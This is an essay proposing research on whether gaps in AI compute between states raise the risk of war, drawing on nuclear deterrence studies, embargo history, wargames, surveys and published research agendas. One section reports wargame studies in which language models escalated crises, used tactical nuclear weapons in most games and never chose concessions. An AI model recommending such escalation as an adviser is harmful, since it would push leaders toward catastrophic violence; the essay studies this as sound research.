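A lead in warheads is probably the closest precedent for a lead in compute between nuclear powers. Kroenig, a political scientist, built a dataset of 52 cases from nuclear crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter that also draws on 52 cases, reports that the superior state was over ten times as likely as the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

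That estimate rests on little data. *Survivability not superiority*, by Higgins et al., counts 26 disputes, which suggests that the 52 cases include each dispute once from each side. If the tenfold difference reflects raw counts, the inferior state got its way in at most two of the 26 disputes, so recoding one or two could change the result a great deal. Higgins et al. also report that the finding disappears under other reasonable statistical models. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that Kroenig has not overcome the long-standing theoretical argument that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other.

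Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) discusses this study alongside Kroenig's. The two results are compatible because Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. A state might gain little from threatening a non-nuclear country and still gain something from a bigger arsenal in a crisis with another nuclear power.

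*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* could reconcile some of the evidence. It finds that superiority is associated with victory in a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A vastly weaker state usually concedes before a crisis begins. If it lets a crisis happen, it probably believes its survival is at stake and will not back down. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might behave the same way, so researchers should also record concessions made before any confrontation.

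Stable deterrence may also move conflict to lower levels. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) reports that a shift from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one makes a militarised dispute 10.5 times as likely. Such disputes range from threats to wars. The usual explanation is that states feel freer to fight small wars when they do not expect a nuclear one.

Bailo and Goldsmith tested this idea with synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened in a single case without some event. To see how Pakistan's bomb affected its relations with India, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose conflicts before 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear power, resembled those of India and Pakistan. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial pair. Bailo and Goldsmith found no such increase for China and India or for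 North Korea and the United States, although there were few years of data after North Korea's first test.

One case in three is weak support for a general rule, but it is a good reason to measure sabotage and border clashes as well as wars. A compute gap that made war less likely might make sabotage and border clashes more common.

### The ability to build a bomb

A state with a lot of compute may be able to build a dangerous AI system even if it hasn't built one. Nuclear scholars use the term latency for a similar condition, in which a state has the technology to make a bomb but hasn't made one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia tried to use latency to deter an attack in 1977. He warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked, and that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace.

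A state with the technology to make nuclear weapons can threaten to build them, threaten to use them once it has built them, or leave rivals unsure whether it already has some. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) tested whether these tactics work. With research assistants and nuclear engineers, Fuhrmann identified about 250 sites in 33 countries for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He then measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them gained this technology. When the state that gained it was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least the next six years. When it was racing, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

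Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, while racing brought a significant risk of preventive attack. But Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, using a different research design, found that latency did not deter military disputes and made American sanctions more likely.

The effect of restraint is also hard to isolate. A government may race for a bomb because its relations with a rival are already getting worse, and those worsening relations could partly explain any later conflict. Fuhrmann compared latent states with similar states that lacked the technology, which helps with this problem, but no dataset includes every threat a government perceives.

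If the finding carries over to AI, rivals would respond to what a state seems to be doing with its chips as well as to how many it has. Fuhrmann (*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, 2026) says that a latent nuclear state gains most if it can make bomb material, can reassure others that it is not building a bomb, and has enough at stake to make its threats believable. Reassurance would be harder with compute, because the same chips can serve customers one month and train a model the next.

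### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's history of attacks on nuclear programmes gives the best idea of how often states use force to stop a rival's technology. These are its main cases up to about 2012.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack during a war | Allies on German-held Norway, 1942–44; Iran on Iraq, 1980; Iraq on Iran, from 1984; United States on Iraq, 1991; Iraq on Israel, 1991 |
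| Attack outside a full-scale war | Israel on Iraq, 1981; United States on Iraq, 1993; United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998; Israel on Syria, 2007 |
| Seriously considered | United States on China, early 1960s; Egypt on Israel, 1967; Soviet Union on China, 1969; Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s; India on Pakistan, 1982–87; Pakistan on India, 1984; United States on North Korea, 1994 |

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider doing so, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. The paper's entry in FORRT's replication atlas records that another team reproduced the coefficient for past violence, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If the coefficient comes from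 a logistic regression, a common choice for rare events, past violence multiplied the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent interval from 2.4 to about 120, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states. That seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own historical account, in which the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. This may be because their data combine attacks with plans that governments seriously considered, while retaliation may matter most when governments decide whether to carry out a plan. Researchers could check by analysing the two stages separately, though with so few cases the answer would be rough.

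Iraq and Syria each had one critical nuclear site when Israel attacked. Iran had several, which Fuhrmann thought made a successful attack less likely, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites anyway in June 2025. All the targets in the second row of the table lacked nuclear weapons, and none of Fuhrmann's cases is a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a state that already had them. This record is therefore more worrying for a non-nuclear country that hosts a rival's data centres than for China or the United States.

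### Adding compute to the standard index of power

Many studies of war measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Singer, Bremer and Stuckey introduced. It averages a state's share of the world total for six items: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Bailo and Goldsmith used it to estimate that India had 47 percent of China's capability on average, and Pakistan had less than 20 percent of India's.

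A researcher could add compute as a seventh item:

new index = (6 × old index + share of world compute) / 7

In recent editions of the index, China has roughly 22 percent of world capability and the United States about 14 percent, largely because China has more people and makes more steel. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and China has 10 percent. Adding these compute shares to the index puts the United States ahead, with about 22 percent to China's 20 percent. The United States leads whenever compute has more than about 11 percent of the total weight. No theory determines what that weight should be, so researchers should report results for several weights.

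Researchers could then test whether the new index predicts disputes better than the old one, but they would have very few disputes to predict. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and observing each pair once a year from 2022 to 2026 gives 950 observations. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, only about 0.5 percent of such observations include a militarised dispute, which would mean about five here. Nearly all the largest compute gaps also involve the United States, so an effect of compute would be hard to distinguish from an effect of having the United States in the pair. The test would need outcomes that happen more often than disputes, such as sanctions, and a separate run without the United States.

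Older data could show whether this kind of revision is worthwhile. Oil became vital to navies and armies in the early twentieth century. If adding oil to the index improves its predictions for the decades that followed, that would be some reason to expect the same from compute. If it doesn't, compute may matter a great deal to armies but still do little to predict which states fight.

### Japan's oil in 1941

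Japan is the most famous case of a state going to war after losing a resource. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon became a complete oil embargo in practice. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had stocks for perhaps two years, or less if it fought. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina, but Japan decided instead to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, which could have interfered with the seizure.

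The political scientist Dale Copeland uses cases like this to support his theory of trade expectations, which holds that dependence on trade encourages peace when leaders expect the trade to continue, but makes war more attractive when they expect to lose it. In Fearon's terms, the embargo lowered Japan's chance of winning a later war and gave it a deadline for deciding.

But Japan was losing relative naval strength as well as oil. Its planners expected their fleet to drop from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, as the United States completed a huge naval programme. They might have chosen war without the embargo, though probably later. Embargoes also don't usually lead to war. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for four decades without provoking an attack, and the United States did not invade any country over the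 Arab oil embargo of 1973. Studying only 1941, a case chosen because it ended in war, cannot show how often embargoes lead to war.

Copeland's theory could still explain the difference, since the Soviet Union had its own oil and industry and the Arab embargo lasted only months. Testing the theory would require a list of all major embargoes since about 1900, with estimates of how much each target depended on the supplier, how long it could hold out and whether it expected the embargo to end. Researchers should base those estimates on documents written before the outcome, because anyone who knows that a war followed will tend to see desperation in the period before it.

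### Oil, steel, uranium and chips

Compute shares something with each of the resources that writers compare it to.

| Resource | How compute resembles it | How compute differs |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | A few suppliers can cut off a large buyer | Chips keep working after a cut-off |
| Steel | Civilian industry and armed forces both need it | Many countries make steel, but very few make advanced chips |
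| Uranium | It is a physical input that inspectors can track | Chips are harder to detect, and trained models are easy to copy |

The difference from oil matters most for the risk of war. Without imports, Japan's navy would eventually have stopped moving. If China lost all access to new chips, the roughly two million H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2025 would keep running for years. A rival whose compute doubled every six months would still widen its lead from 7 to 1 to 28 to 1 within a year, but China's armed forces would not be about to stop working. China would also gain less than Japan from seizing the source, because Japan could repair captured oil wells, whereas Taiwan's chip factories depend on Dutch machines and foreign suppliers.

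Steel is the best precedent for compute as a general measure of strength. A state's steel output was once a good indicator of how many guns and ships it could build. It is now a much weaker one, yet the index still counts it. Compute could lose its value as a measure faster than steel did, for example if better algorithms let a few chips do the work of many.

Uranium is the most studied strategic resource. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many propose controlling chips the way governments control bomb material. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model spreads its capabilities with no close nuclear parallel. AI also differs in that private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early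 on.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because failures can be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, and one of the reviewed studies attributes this to the superpowers having become vulnerable to each other. If that is right, an agreement on compute may have to wait until the gap narrows. But this is the history of a single technology, and Hatz cites several scholars who warn against drawing firm conclusions from it.

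### Studies that could start now

Researchers can already study how governments react to chip controls, without waiting for a war over compute. An event study compares a rival's behaviour just before and just after a sudden change. The United States tightened its controls on chips for China in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after the last of these changes, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

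One quick reaction is weak evidence of the average reaction. Suppose China normally takes ten hostile steps against the United States a month. If tightenings had no effect, researchers would expect about 30 steps in total in the month after each of three tightenings. They would need to see about 41 to be fairly confident of a real increase, so they would probably miss any increase smaller than a third.

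*Atomic Ambiguity* is a precedent for measuring friendly behaviour too. It uses event data (records of individual acts between states) to study whether nuclear latency affects cooperation. A study of chip controls could combine four kinds of record.

| Behaviour | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export bans | Official announcements | Governments may have prepared them months earlier |
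| Cyber operations | Reports by governments and security firms | Victims may discover them late or stay silent |
| Military exercises | Taiwan's daily counts of Chinese aircraft | Weather and training schedules also affect the counts |
| Diplomatic contacts | Published meetings and calls | Secret talks are missing |

Researchers should look at the four separately before combining them, because a single hostility score would hide differences among them. For example, China might respond to a chip ban with sanctions while its generals keep talking to the Pentagon.

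Researchers can also compare countries that faced controls with similar ones that did not. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world but exempted 18 close partners, including Germany and the Netherlands but not Poland or Switzerland. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. For about four months, then, Poland expected to lose access to chips but never did. If Polish officials began seeking other suppliers during that time while their Dutch counterparts did not, that would support Copeland's emphasis on expectations. It would not be direct evidence about war, because Poland was not going to fight the United States over chips. The November 2026 rule allows a similar comparison between Malaysia and neighbours that the rule does not cover.

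Synthetic control suits cases in which no single country is a good match. Researchers could compare Malaysia with a weighted average of several countries not subject to the controls, and see whether Malaysia moves closer to China than that average does after November 2026. To judge whether a difference is due to luck, they would repeat the analysis for each comparison country as if it had faced the controls. With 20 comparison countries, Malaysia would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest difference by luck, so even that result would be only moderately strong evidence. The method would work less well for the United States and China, because no combination of other rivals closely resembles them.

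### Controls that follow bad relations

All these designs face the problem that governments restrict chips when relations are already poor. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large exercises around the island and cut off several military talks. The first big chip controls came two months later. A researcher who compared that autumn with the summer might conclude that the controls calmed China, when the summer had been unusually tense. Someone who compared 2023 with 2021 might attribute damage from the visit to the controls.

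Researchers can reduce this problem by plotting hostility over the year before each control. If it was already rising, they should not attribute its continued rise to the control. They can also track behaviour that chips should not affect, such as disputes over fishing. If those disputes jumped at the same time, relations were probably getting worse overall. The best evidence would come from controls whose timing had little to do with the target, such as those delayed by a court ruling or a change of administration.

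### Peace that hides near misses

A long peace can also make a dangerous rivalry look safe. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller conflicts during the Cold War carried a high risk of great-power war, and that none broke out because governments managed that risk, sometimes only barely.

The data are too limited to rule that out. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict in Bailo and Goldsmith's data have 193 years of shared history in total, and Fuhrmann's record lists no case in which one member of a pair attacked the other's nuclear programme. If each year is an independent trial, zero attacks in 193 years is compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.5 percent a year, or about 14 percent over a decade.

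Attacks that governments considered but didn't carry out can provide some of the information missing from records of actual attacks. Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. A dataset that counts only attacks would not distinguish that episode from a year in which no one considered a strike. Researchers could instead record how far each government went, from discussing an attack to planning, approving and launching one. For compute, they would include plans to sabotage data centres as well as plans to bomb them.

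Such a dataset would always undercount recent plans. Historians learned of many of these plans decades later from archives and memoirs, so a low count for the 2020s would long remain weak evidence that few plans were made. Researchers could estimate the shortfall by checking how many of the plans now known from the 1960s and 1970s became public within five years.

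## Wargames, simulations and studies of what decision makers believe

Archives open slowly, so researchers who want to know what today's leaders believe have to ask people or watch them make decisions in invented crises. Better chip counts can't replace this work because, as Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a mistaken fear can be enough to cause an attack.

Two sides can also interpret the same moves differently. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

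Researchers need to know what decision makers believe about the gap in computing power: how large it is, whether it will grow, and what the leading state could do with its advantage.

### What players do when they fall behind

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, partly by rolling dice.

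*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. In "quite a few" games, the runner-up launched an attack to stop the front-runner from reaching the most advanced AI. The attacker was usually a government allied with a company, such as China with Tencent or the United States with Microsoft. Chinese teams attacked more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

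In the games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the game world less stable. Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. This fits the estimate that a blockade of Taiwan would achieve little late in a race. But the facilitators decided how much a blockade slowed research, so the games provide little independent evidence about the size of that effect. They are better evidence about how players reacted to the shortage.

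In the games, large gaps in either military or cyber power were destabilising, but a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber build-up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be because teams build armies in public but can build cyber forces in secret. Compute could fall in between, since rivals can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

All of these findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew a good deal about AI, and many came from groups worried about its dangers. The game also rewards aggression to some extent, because a government can win by accumulating military or cyber power. The results make attacks by the runner-up worth studying, but they can't show how often such attacks would happen or whether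 a larger gap would make them more likely.

### Beliefs about the value of being first

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players advise an American president during an AI crisis. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 of these two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players per exercise.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which players learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but undermine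 crisis stability. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

RAND's exercise is useful evidence on the link between belief and behaviour, but the players held their beliefs before it began. Someone who distrusts China may both expect a lasting advantage and favour aggressive action, without either view causing the other. RAND could test whether expecting a lasting lead changes behaviour by giving half the groups an intelligence assessment that the lead would last for years, and the other half one that China would catch up within months. The exercise also has only an American side, so it cannot show how a Chinese government would respond.

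A third project, from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, is a game set in a crisis over Taiwan. In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (2024) asked players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities how to use a new AI tool as tensions rose between China and the United States. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024. This design can show how people use AI under pressure. To study how they react to a rival's lead instead, researchers could use the same crisis, keep the tool unchanged and vary what players learn about China's compute.

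### Language models in leaders' seats

Language models can play hundreds of wargames in the time people take to play one. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues found that the models of the time tended to escalate. Lamparth's team also found them more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated in some games.

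In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. One side had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games, depending on the model. They never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

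GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles Fearon's declining state, which attacks because it expects to do worse later. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and storyline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results from a few runs of their own game. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and avoided war. They still avoided war when League and Dawson shifted the balance of power by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave Red an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

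If that result holds up, an experiment on compute gaps could mostly measure the effect of the players' instructions. A researcher who told the weaker side to "prevent the rival's dominance" would already be encouraging an attack. But League and Dawson ran too few games to be sure, and their players could write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

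Researchers have to test whether models resemble human players. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as American students in four simulations, including one on the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

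Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, so a model can reproduce a general trend while getting most individual choices wrong. The students' choices are also an imperfect standard, because other students, or experienced officials, might have chosen differently. Researchers should have several human groups play each role to measure how often people agree.

Running the same model more often does not solve this problem because, as League and Dawson point out, every copy has the same biases, so a thousand runs can give a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was repeating history. A model playing a Taiwan crisis could similarly repeat the many scenarios analysts have published. Games between models are weak evidence about what a human leader would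 do, but they are good evidence about what an AI adviser might recommend, which will matter more as governments use such advisers.

### An experiment on the gap itself

None of these games randomly varied the compute gap. An experiment could do so by giving every group the same crisis, such as a naval confrontation between two nuclear-armed states, and changing only three facts in the briefing.

| Fact in the briefing | One half of the games | The other half |
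|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Trend | Steady for two years | Will double within a year |
| Visibility | Inspectors have confirmed the ratio | The true ratio could be half or twice the estimate |

Combining these facts gives eight versions of the crisis. The briefing should give the same best estimate of the compute ratio whether or not inspectors have confirmed it, so that confirmation does not also change how large the gap appears. It should also say that the two states have equal economies and nuclear forces. Otherwise players may assume that the state with ten times the compute is richer and better armed, and react to that.

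Before the first move, players would write down how large they think the gap is, whether they expect it to grow, and how likely they think the leader is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. These answers would help explain a finding that the gap had no effect. If a growing gap made players expect domination and they still did not attack, the link between belief and behaviour would be weak. If the briefing did not change their expectations, the experiment would not have tested that link.

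The researchers should define escalation in advance, for example as an order to attack or sabotage the rival's forces or data centres. They should also record alerts, offers and early concessions. Both sides need human players, because the leading state may be tempted to attack when its lead starts to shrink. A later round could study this with a version in which the trailing state is catching up.

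The trend should matter most if the commitment problem drives attacks, and confirmation by inspectors should matter most if disagreements about strength do.

### How many games it would take

Suppose players escalate in 20 percent of games when the gap in computing power is steady and in 35 percent when it is growing. Researchers would need about 138 games in each condition, 276 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more games.

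| Rise in the share of games with escalation | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|
| From 20 to 50 percent | 39 |
| From 20 to 35 percent | 138 |
| From 20 to 30 percent | 294 |
| From 20 to 25 percent | 1,094 |

At the pace of Intelligence Rising, 276 games would take about 25 years. RAND's team could run them in a little over five years if it did nothing else. With ten players in each game, the experiment would need 2,760 people. Each game would produce only one independent result, because its players influence each other.

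The same 276 games, divided among the eight versions, can test the separate effects of the ratio, the trend and the level of visibility, because every game includes all three. It would take about four times as many games, or 1,100, to find out whether one of these facts changes the effect of another by the same 15 points, for instance whether a growing gap is more dangerous when nobody can confirm it.

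Short written crises, or vignettes, would take much less time. A player could read two pages, choose a response and finish in 15 minutes. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that the game Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours and that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. But vignettes lose what makes such games interesting, including negotiation, deception and a rival who responds. They can test whether a growing gap in computing power makes an attack look more attractive at first, but not whether talks would then calm the players.

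Having each player make several decisions would reduce the number of players needed even more. Suppose each player responds to eight vignettes, and people who attack in one are somewhat more likely to attack in the others, with a correlation of 0.3. If each player sees only steady gaps or only growing ones, the eight decisions provide as much information as about 2.6 independent decisions, and the study needs about 108 players. If each player instead sees four vignettes with a steady gap and four with a growing one, differences in players' aggressiveness largely cancel out. About 25 players might then be enough, but they may guess what the study is about, and 25 people are too few to represent a country's officials.

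Five centres, each running games as often as RAND does, could also share the work and finish 276 games in just over a year. Every centre would have to run all eight versions, because if one ran only the steady gaps and another only the growing ones, a difference between their players or facilitators would look like an effect of compute. The centres would also need a shared script and rules for deciding what happens, because the three Intelligence Rising facilitators sometimes resolved similar moves differently.

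Designers could test a crisis scenario with language models before inviting people to play. If the models attack in nearly every version, or in none, the designers can revise the scenario. To replace human players, though, models would have to respond to changes in the gap in computing power as people do. Suppose a model escalates in 60 percent of games with a steady gap and 75 percent with a growing one. If people escalate at different rates but show the same 15-point increase, the model could still be useful for measuring the effect of a growing gap.

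Even that test would be imprecise. With 138 human games in each condition, the measured 15-point rise would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a model whose escalation rate rose by anywhere from 5 to 25 points would fit the human results. Researchers would therefore need a large human study before they could trust models to replace human players.

### Surveys of officials and the public

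In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a short text and compare their answers. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who used this method to study how people see AI in nuclear crises. Their work suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry them out. Researchers could use the same method to study compute by varying how much of it the text says a rival has.

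Large enough samples are much easier to get from the public. About 2,200 respondents would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent in support for an attack. Researchers would need about 4,400 in each country to detect a five-point difference in that effect between two countries. They could start with the United States and China, then add countries such as Malaysia and the Netherlands, which depend on the leading powers or supply them.

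Officials are more relevant than the public but harder to recruit. A survey of 200 officials could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 20 to 38 percent. Serving Chinese officials are unlikely to take part in a foreign survey about attacking the United States, so researchers might have to rely on retired officers and policy scholars. Asking officials and the public the same questions would show whether they react to the gap in computing power in the same way. If they do, the larger public samples would be more useful for predicting officials' reactions.

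Some respondents may also repeat their government's position instead of their own. A list experiment can reduce this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Our country will never catch up in AI." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive one, and no individual has had to reveal that opinion. This method gives less precise estimates than asking directly, so it needs much larger samples.

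Surveys can show which facts change people's first reactions. But respondents have no intelligence staff or allies to consult, and nothing happens to them if they choose war. Public opinion may also affect a government most before a crisis, when the government decides whether to spend money or sign an agreement, and least in the hours when it decides whether to strike.

### What governments write about compute

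Official writing offers evidence about decision makers who will never answer a survey. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the United States increasingly sees China's AI as a strategic threat, while American rules on AI are widely seen in China as an attempt to contain the country. Researchers could test such claims by collecting speeches, plans, military journals and official newspapers from both countries and coding every passage about compute.

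Two readers would independently record which country each passage describes as ahead, whether it expects the gap to grow, what military consequences it mentions and what response it recommends. They would first need to agree on definitions. The usual Chinese term for computing power, *suanli*, covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so a claim about national *suanli* may have little to do with advanced AI.

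Governments also write to persuade. An American defence official asking Congress for money has a reason to exaggerate China's progress, and a Chinese newspaper has a reason to play down the damage from export controls. Changes within one publication are therefore more informative than its general tone. If a military journal always exaggerates by about the same amount, a sudden increase in predictions that the American lead will grow could still reflect a real change in opinion. Researchers could look for such changes after each tightening of chip controls, but they would have to check whether censors or editors had also received new instructions.

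Language models could sort far more documents than people could read, but they may introduce bias. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* which found that models prompted in the language of a country where the state tightly controls the press give answers more favourable to that country's government. People should therefore check a random sample in both languages. Even if the documents are coded accurately, they would show only what institutions were willing to publish. The most important assessments of a rival's compute are probably secret, and a leader may not believe the public ones.

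### Checking games against events

Researchers could use changes in export controls to test how well wargames predict real decisions. Shortly before an expected change, several groups would play the Chinese government and choose a response from a fixed list, such as restricting mineral exports, opening talks or doing nothing. Researchers would seal the results and compare them with what Beijing did over the next 90 days. They would also record a baseline prediction that Beijing would repeat its previous response. If the players' choices were no more accurate than the baseline over about ten changes, researchers would have little reason to trust the same kind of game about a more dangerous crisis.

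Success would justify more confidence in games about sanctions and diplomacy, but it would be much weaker evidence about orders to attack. League and Dawson note that nobody has fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no real decisions to compare with the most violent moves in a game.

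## Existing research agendas and the institutions that could carry them out

Several organisations have published research agendas on AI and international security. Many of the questions in them are about how much compute each country has, and many are about how to prevent a war over AI. Hardly any are about how the distribution of compute affects the risk of such a war.

### What the published agendas ask

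The longest list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks advanced AI will probably lead to human extinction unless countries restrict it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team sets out about 400 questions, most of them under four scenarios:

- Governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
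- The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- Companies carry on with little regulation.
- Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, as in MAIM.

The team rates the risk of war as low if governments prepare a halt, medium if companies carry on as they are, and high if the United States races to develop AI or countries threaten sabotage. These ratings are judgements, and the team openly favours a halt.

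MIRI treats the compute gap as something to measure. Its team asks whether the gap will keep the United States ahead and for how long, how much compute Chinese companies have, and how much the United States would have if it pooled its companies' chips. These questions are meant to establish how secure the American lead is. The team separately asks how likely a conflict would be during an American race, but does not link that likelihood to the size of the gap.

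Its questions about sabotage are more relevant. The team thinks peace in that scenario depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level (the breakout time). Dismantling data centres would lengthen the breakout time. Researchers could measure this effect by estimating how many months each halving of a country's compute would add. The team admits that many of its questions still need this kind of work before anyone could study them.

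Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They also propose a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Because it counts output instead of chips, more efficient Chinese models would narrow the American lead by this measure.

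They ask about power, however, and propose no study of how leaders would react to a gap. The 18 interviewees they list have all worked mainly for American institutions, so the interviews provide little evidence of how Chinese officials see the matter.

Sastry and colleagues appended a list of research directions to their 2024 paper, when the main question was still whether governments could regulate compute at all. They ask how to verify claims about compute without exposing secrets, and whether strict rules would drive developers to other countries. They also ask how long compute can keep growing, since on the trends of the time a single leading training run would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP in 2032. A limit on spending would matter to the gap in compute, because followers could catch up if the leader's compute stopped growing. But the appendix covers amounts of compute rather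 than ratios between rivals.

RAND's programme is the most directly concerned with war. According to RAND's *Stability*, its researchers assess how competition to develop advanced AI affects crises and strategic stability, and look for strategies to prevent a great-power conflict. That description does not mention compute, but RAND's work so far includes race models, the Rideout strategy and Mazarr's case for mutual restraint, and compute could be added to any of these as a variable.

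Patell and Guest end *Demonstrating Restraint* with a list of research questions. They ask how a state could promise restraint without inviting unreasonable demands, how several states could restrain themselves together, and whether restraint would prevent war better than deliberately keeping a balance of AI capabilities. To answer the last question, researchers would need to estimate how much an imbalance adds to the risk of war, but the list does not include that estimate.

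### Who could do the work

Pruet and colleagues say that no coherent programme or organisation coordinates research on this scale. They name several groups that have made a start, including RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Stanford. No single institution could do all of this research, because the tasks require different kinds of access.

| Task | Who could do it | What they would need |
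|---|---|---|
| Count each country's compute | Epoch AI, Chinese research institutes | Cloud companies' records |
| Estimate how compute speeds up research | AI companies, with METR checking | Permission to publish |
| Test AI on military tasks | Government AI institutes, national laboratories | Unreleased models, more staff |
| Compare crises between rivals | Universities, peace research institutes | Compute data by state and year |
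| Run games and surveys | RAND, universities in both countries | Chinese participants |
| Find hidden compute | Intelligence agencies | A safe way to publish estimates |
| Produce findings both sides accept | UN bodies, joint US-Chinese teams | Political support |

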